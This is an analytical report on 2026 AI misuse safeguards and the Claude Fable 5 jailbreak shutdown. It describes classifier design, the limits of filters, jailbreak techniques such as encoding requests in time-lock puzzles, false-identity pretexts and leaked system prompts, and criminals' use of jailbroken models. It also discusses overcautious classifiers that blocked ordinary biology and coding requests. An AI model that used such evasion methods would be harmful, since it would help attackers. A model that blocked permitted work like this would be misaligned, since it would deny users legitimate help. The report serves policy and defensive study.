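At launch, Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards. The user still got an answer because the system passed flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy"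 (Fortune, June 2026).

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) defends the choice to release the model with a less precise filter. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Most questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

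An 85% cut in blocked requests suggests that the original filter was very crude. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure for how many more it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much protection was lost.

Safeguards can also disrupt unrelated work. In a software blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The two models have identical parameters, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

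OpenAI made a similar choice. It says in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Many of the additional blocks may be false alarms, so the increase doesn't mean that the safeguards miss only a tenth as much. OpenAI acknowledges the friction blocking causes and lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

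### Do the layers fail together?

If three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests, together they let through 0.1% when their failures are independent, but up to 10%, the same as a single layer, when they miss the same requests.

A small overlap in what the layers miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are disguised in a way that defeats all three layers, and the layers' other misses are independent. About 1.1% of harmful requests then get through, more than ten times as many as if all misses were independent. An attacker who looks for such disguises will make the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

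Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between some of their own classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two external classifiers, even though the two external classifiers took more compute to run. These results make sense because external classifiers examine the text, while the probe examines the model's activations.

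So layers that use different information probably add more than copies of the same filter. However, the two classifiers learned from much the same examples, and the test used old jailbreaks whose creators weren't trying to defeat the combination. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its visible output. But Arditi and colleagues found that some machine-written attacks suppress the refusal direction, so attackers can change activations too, at least in open-weight models.

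Layers can also block different stages of a harmful project. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards create barriers at every stage. If a project needed ten answers, and each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all ten on the first try would be about 0.1%. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the same technique works at every step. Unlimited retries weaken it too, so the barriers work best if the provider notices repeated failed attempts.

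### Can a filter be perfect?

Filters also have theoretical limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can screen inputs or outputs perfectly in a practical amount of computing time.

Their main proof, which concerns input filters, uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set minimum amount of time. An attacker hides the harmful instruction inside a puzzle. The model runs for long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so blocking strange-looking text wouldn't help.

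The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied, which they certainly are, and that the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic because providers want filters to be cheap to run. Its least realistic requirement is a model built specially for the proof, with behaviour that Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. The theorem therefore shows that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that filters must fail for Claude or GPT.

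They also prove versions that cover slower filters, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

Ball and colleagues' result on output filters covers even a filter that runs for longer than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to judge. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. Detailed instructions for a known weapon are much easier to recognise, so the result has little bearing on the answers that Anthropic's classifiers mainly target.

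Ball and colleagues' proofs support the claim that no external filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that no external filter can make any model safe. The proofs also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't cover probes, which use the results of the model's own computation.

A milder form of the same problem can occur in practice when a filter is built from a small model. Weaker models are worse at decoding disguised text, so the filter may fail to decode a request that the large model behind it can.

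### Looking across many interactions

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI but triggered many flags in the process. The institute ran its tests on accounts exempt from bans, and says ordinary accounts with that many flags would probably have been closed. It concludes that improving classifiers may not be enough, and that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

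Counting flags per account gives much stronger evidence of misuse than any single flag. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, an innocent person who sends 1,000 requests gets half a flag on average. The chance of getting ten or more would be less than one in a billion if false alarms were independent, but they aren't. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day might collect ten flags in a morning, so someone has to look at what the requests were about before closing the account.

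Providers can also respond with a milder measure than a ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A user flagged by mistake then loses some answers but not the account. OpenAI also monitors these users across conversations, which can expose a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts.

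Attackers can avoid account limits by opening more accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on a related problem, the unauthorised use of one company's model to train a rival's, notes reports of attackers working through many accounts in different places. It adds that existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only in hindsight.

A provider could instead compare requests across all accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that judging groups of similar requests together cut the February attack's success rate from 77% to 0%, but that attacks adapted to this defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

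A provider that notices a jailbreak has to fix it quickly. Anthropic's method suits this because the company can add a new kind of attack to the rules and training examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic has said it is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports day and night, and OpenAI runs a similar rapid-response programme.

However, a quick fix can be crude. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June, which made it flag more harmless coding requests. A provider can also fix only the jailbreaks it notices, so an attacker who finds one elsewhere and uses it sparingly may keep it for a long time.

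### Reserving abilities for vetted users

A provider often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is legitimate. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and the only difference is whether the target's owner agreed to the attack. Trusted-access programmes therefore check who the user is. Vetting lowers the probability *p* that a given request is harmful, so the provider can block fewer requests from vetted users without accepting more risk per allowed request.

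Both leading developers now use such programmes. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to approved partners, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune reported in September 2026 that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

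These programmes are probably the best available answer to dual use, but they favour established organisations. An independent researcher or a small hospital may struggle to qualify, and outsiders can't check the choices if the list of approved users is secret. The weaker filters on a vetted account would also make misuse easier if a criminal stole the login or a vetted employee abused it.

Trusted access also depends on the filters applied to everyone else. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards could give an ordinary customer abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners. A provider could avoid this by giving the public a less capable model, but the public would then lose the stronger model's other abilities too.

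### Removing dangerous material from training data

Filtering a model's training data could in principle stop even a jailbreak that gets past every other layer, because the model can't reveal what it never learned. The effect of filtering, like that of refusal training, stays with an open-weight model after someone downloads it.

Developers say little about how much they filter their training data. In its description of GPT-5.6's training data, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content. The description gives sexual material involving minors as an example but doesn't mention knowledge of weapons.

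Data filtering conflicts with trusted access. A developer can loosen a classifier for a vetted virologist in moments, but can't provide knowledge that was filtered out of the training data without training the model further or keeping a second version.

Even when dangerous information is filtered out of its training data, a capable model may work out missing steps from general chemistry or biology, and one with web access can look them up. Filtering therefore seems best suited to specialised details that are hard to deduce or find. It seems much less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to break software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

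## What happened when a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government restricted both models because of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

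### From release to shutdown

Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic as saying the company also told the government the planned release date several times and heard no objection.

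The tests did find weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Fable 5 model card in reporting that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal one.

Public claims of jailbreaks followed the release, including one by Pliny that Anthropic disputed. The security writer Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restrictions. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes such claims and denials as having become as predictable as the product launches.

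The government acted on a different report, from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

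The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his order that Anthropic apply for a licence before transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order also covered deemed exports, in which controlled technology is given to a foreign national inside the United States. It therefore shut out customers abroad, foreign residents of the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had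 no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### The case that the risk was serious

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side the next day in a post on X, which *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks presented this account as his belief, based on conversations with people inside and outside government.

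He mainly argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber abilities get them. He added that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, so it was in a weak position to call a jailbreak of it minor.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. A technique that has so far exposed only simple flaws might expose harder ones, and officials could hardly have ruled that out in a day.

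Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials accuse the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

Semafor, a news site, also reported a worry that a China-linked group might already have used the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) explains that such access could have let the group reverse-engineer Mythos or train another model on its answers. But Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

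### The case that it was routine

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as narrow. It essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that several unrestricted products didn't already offer.

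Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that models must be able to help defenders in this way. She says in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers tested the technique on publicly known flaws and on code they had planted bugs in, and that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

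Moussouris doesn't deny that there was a jailbreak. By her account, the researchers set out to get past Fable 5's guardrails and did so in several stages, producing test scripts that someone could turn into working exploits. She argues that the output was ordinary defensive work and that officials misread the paper. She is the best-qualified outsider to have commented publicly on the paper's contents, though she got the paper from Anthropic.

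Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers could hardly release new ones, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the restrictions "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the controls could make AI companies less open with the government.

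### What the public record leaves unsettled

Anthropic's tests don't fully settle Sacks's argument. They show that other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but they don't show what Fable 5 could do with the same technique on harder code. Known flaws and planted bugs are a poor way to tell a very strong model from a fairly strong one, because both may find all of them. Some of the known flaws may also have been in the models' training data.

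A better test would apply the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If jailbroken Fable 5 found them, Sacks would be right to worry, even if Amazon's examples were unremarkable. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

It is also unclear what companies other than Amazon told officials. CNAS writes that several companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, but most public discussion concerns only Amazon's report. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

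The accounts also disagree on what Amodei refused. Sacks describes a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model, while Anthropic's source describes a demand to withdraw it within 90 minutes because of a threat that nobody would explain. Both could be partly true. Retraining a classifier takes longer than 90 minutes, so a demand for an immediate fix would have amounted to a demand for withdrawal.

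Motives are even harder to establish. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denies any connection with that dispute. Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and it is unclear whether its researchers tested Fable 5 on their own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often consult it on security and that it doesn't discuss the details.

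### The fix and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the technical talks involved the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director, the White House science office, a Treasury official and Lutnick's department. One source thought a single technical problem would normally involve far fewer agencies.

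Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so this order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. His explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a controlled product reaches someone who shouldn't have it. His wording doesn't make clear whether the risk had fallen since 12 June or officials had at first overestimated it.

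The main technical change was a retrained safety classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers one technique that Anthropic had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led Lutnick to act.

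The change also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, and its later update to reduce false alarms covered only biology. Users had already complained about the model's strictness when it was first released, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted the trade-off, saying that nobody could stop the technique from working without making models worse at finding bugs and testing patches.

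The classifier may have added little security. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone who repeats Amazon's requests may still get the answers. The classifier would help mainly if the same technique could also have drawn out capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it could.

### What Anthropic promised the government

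According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell officials about any malicious activity it saw, to seek out security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised joint research teams, computing power for government testing, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

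With early access, officials should already have their own test results when someone reports a jailbreak. But the government had also helped test Fable 5 before its release, and it still had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was.

The effects reached other companies within weeks. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". In France and Britain, several politicians took the shutdown as proof that their countries relied too heavily on American AI.

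### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

For two decades, software security has had a common scale for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but there was no similar scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that this left developers unsure which findings to fix first and governments unsure when to act. Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

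The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain (*C*) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth (*B*) is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
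- Ease of weaponisation (*W*) is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability (*D*) is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores 0.

If *C* is 0, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or informational. Otherwise the assessor adds the scores,

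total = *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*

and converts the total into a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

Simply adding up the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A secret, narrow and laborious technique with a capability gain of 4 might total 4, as might a technique with a capability gain of 1 and three more points for being fairly broad, easy and well known. The first may be much more dangerous in the hands of a government's hackers, so an accurate rating depends heavily on the assessors' willingness to raise the level.

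### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic applies the scale to Log4Shell, its example of how uplift changes over time. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would be high. Breadth would be 0 if the technique found only this flaw, and discoverability would be 0 if a trusted tester kept the technique confidential, so the total could be modest. But the draft lists a new, hard-to-find, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, so the assessors could still rate the jailbreak as severe.

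If someone used the same technique on a present-day model and got the same output, the capability gain would be 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even if the technique were widely available online and worked on the first try.

A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 that it received in 2021. The CJS scale measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, which is a better guide to whether a developer should pull a model. But a CJS score can become out of date, and it can fall even when the public is no safer. For example, if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model provide less capability gain, which can lower their scores.

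Amazon's technique would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, because it provided no capability gain. By Sacks's account, it gave access to Mythos's abilities and might deserve a 4 on that criterion. The scale wouldn't have ended the argument, but it would have focused it on how much capability the technique added, which both sides could test.

### Two other versions

CNAS had published its own four criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three of Anthropic's criteria.

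| What the criterion measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum, as Ferreira describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth | Universality | Scope |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not listed separately |
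| Whether it lasts through long tasks | Not scored separately | Depth | Not listed separately |

CNAS's extra criterion, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that works throughout a long agentic task. The distinction matters for cyberattacks because they take many steps, but Anthropic's draft covers it only indirectly, under breadth. Anthropic's scale separates the skill needed to use a technique from the difficulty of obtaining it, while CNAS combines them. That separation is worth keeping because a published technique can still be hard to use.

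All three versions treat what the attacker gains as important. This agreement is useful because much of the public argument in June was about how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic defended itself largely by arguing that the jailbreak gave an attacker little.

### Who should do the scoring?

A developer knows its model best and can score a report fastest, but a high severity score may reduce its sales or lead the government to intervene. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even when the tester is as established as FAR.AI, developers listen but contest the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act.

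Assessors can't lower a provisional level, which limits this bias, but only after the first step. If a developer scores capability gain as 0, the assessment ends, regardless of the other criteria. That score also depends on which rival models and tools the developer chooses for comparison.

An association of developers would only partly solve this problem. Its members would have some interest in exposing one another's weaknesses, but they would all benefit from a lenient scale.

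CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA assess reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try variants, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from a simple patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, a shutdown. This process would have supplied much of the evidence missing in June. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, and officials in a dispute with a company may be tempted to overstate a jailbreak's severity, just as the company is tempted to understate it.

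The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have less at stake, but it would need skilled testers and access to the models. Until one exists, the developer could issue a provisional score within hours, and CAISI or a body such as UK AISI could check the capability gain with its own tests and publish its reasons. The other three criteria are easier for outsiders to judge from the technique itself.

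## Who misuses jailbroken models, and what do they gain over models without safeguards?

Criminals, state-linked hackers and propagandists have misused commercial AI models, and many apparently didn't need a jailbreak. Those who did could often have used a model with no working safeguards instead. The benefit of a jailbreak therefore depends on how much better the protected model was.

### Trim's attack service

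A Russian-speaking hacker who calls himself Trim tried to build a business on jailbreaks. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, describes his posts on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. In March 2026 Trim published a guide to six ways of getting Claude Opus to write malware. He said that his income depended on them and that one worked 90% of the time. Another forum member confirmed his methods in a detailed reply.

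In June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which he said could scan a website for weaknesses and produce a report in under ten minutes. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the most serious vulnerabilities, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote reports on how to exploit them. Fourteen ordinary scanning programs did the rest of the work.

It is unclear whether the business succeeded. Trim gave the first 50 testers free access. Maor says Trim was looking for partners to help him make money from the tool, and Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, says Trim named some. Neither source mentions a paying customer or a victim. It is also hard to tell how much Claude added to the scanners, which security testers commonly use.

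Trim said he had adapted Claude's instructions from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden text that a developer places before a user's messages. Maor considers this a significant escalation because he thinks the system prompt is the main thing that determines what Fable 5 refuses. But Fable 5 also has refusal training and separate classifiers, and Opus 4.8 wouldn't gain Fable 5's abilities by being given its instructions.

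The public evidence about Trim comes from his own posts. Neither Maor nor Mascellino says whether Anthropic had detected him.

### Cases from threat reports

Developers publish reports on some of the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes misuse of Gemini and other models. Security companies also find cases, such as that of the lone fraudster in Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*.

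In the table, "none described" means that the company explained the misuse without mentioning a jailbreak.

| Who | Was a jailbreak needed? | What the model contributed | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected state spies, 2025 | Yes | Claude carried out much of a hacking campaign | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | None described | Claude helped run phishing and rebuilt malware that security software had detected | Anthropic's investigators |
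| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | None described | Claude explored victims' systems and extracted data | Anthropic's investigators |
| UNC2814, a state-linked group | Yes, a simple one based on a false identity | Gemini looked for flaws in routers and other devices | Google's threat researchers |
| Lone Russian-speaking fraudster | Yes | Gemini wrote political posts, guessed victims' passwords and ran a chatbot | Trend Micro's researchers |
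| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Not for most of the work | Claude wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | A tip from outside investigators |
| Chinese dating-app studio | No, the instructions looked like ordinary role-play | Claude played over 4,700 fake people | Anthropic's investigators |
| Platform serving virologists | Claude's classifier blocked the request | Claude later edited research papers and wrote code for the platform | The blocked request |

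When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign, it said the attackers had jailbroken Claude, partly by pretending to do defensive security work. It may have left such details out of its reports on later cyber cases, so their absence doesn't prove that those hackers met no refusals.

In other cases Claude had little to refuse. The dating-app studio told at least 25,000 people that its service was fully human, but nothing in a conversation revealed the fraud to Claude. A buyer evading sanctions on Russia asked for supplier lists and price quotes, requests that Anthropic describes as individually mundane. Claude did refuse the propagandist's most extreme request, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

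OpenAI's cases also include many ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that the writer isn't a native speaker, and a model will write a friendly message to a stranger without a jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes Russian-language groups trying to refine parts of malware, and reports that attackers mostly added AI to tools they already had. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing.

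Google's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were mostly unable to get past the guardrails of Gemini and other models. By May 2026, the group UNC2814 was using simple false identities in requests for help finding vulnerabilities. This one example doesn't show that the guardrails had weakened, because defenders also routinely ask for help finding flaws.

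### What the models contributed

Attackers mostly used the models for labour. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic says such campaigns would previously have required teams of skilled people.

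Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The broad methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, were familiar, but some attackers found new flaws. The activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software. A group in China that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products and network equipment around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in a month.

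Google found a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let attackers bypass two-factor authentication. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini, and nobody has said publicly which model it was or whether the criminals had to jailbreak it.

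AI also speeds up attacks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that one criminal group used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. By November 2026, Google was reporting that attackers had used an AI framework that autonomously turned flaws into working attacks (Arghire, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, 2026).

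The broadest figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds were used to develop malware, but only 6.5% were used to move through a network after a break-in. The share that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge better detection may explain some of the rise.

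Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score. This suggests that Claude was useful to unskilled attackers as well as experts. However, Claude itself graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and tool use, and the score measures risk, not harm done.

### The market in access

Criminals also sell access to commercial models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, found more than half a dozen such services. One of them, Poison Claude, offered cheap access to Claude by exploiting free credits from cloud providers. Its operator could see every customer's prompts.

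Cheap access isn't necessarily jailbroken, because the model may still refuse. Xanthorox comes closer to a jailbreak service. Its sellers call it an independent model, but Google says it relies on jailbroken commercial models. Customers can't easily check what they are buying. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold "Claude" access that secretly led to a different model, and also stole its customers' Claude logins.

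In June 2026, a jailbreak seller on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, according to the security company ZeroFox. ZeroFox found no offers of jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but Anthropic had released both models only that month.

### Could attackers use open-weight models instead?

Critics of safeguards argue that, because attackers can run open-weight models without refusals or monitoring, a closed model's safeguards protect only the abilities that open models lack. Suppose *C* is what a jailbroken closed model could do for an attacker, and *O* is what the best open-weight model could do without refusals. The most that the closed model's safeguards can deny the attacker is

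*C* − *O*

If the open model is just as capable, this is zero.

The best open-weight models are slightly less capable overall than the best closed ones. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that they had trailed by four months on average since January. The Chinese company Moonshot then narrowed the gap in July with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked third overall on Artificial Analysis' general index.

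If open models trail closed ones by about four months, safeguards would protect a new ability for about that long. Each new closed model would bring new abilities to protect. But the four-month estimate is an average across many kinds of task, and the gap in hacking or virology could be much larger or smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since August.

For some tasks, a jailbroken model may offer no advantage over a model without safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found.

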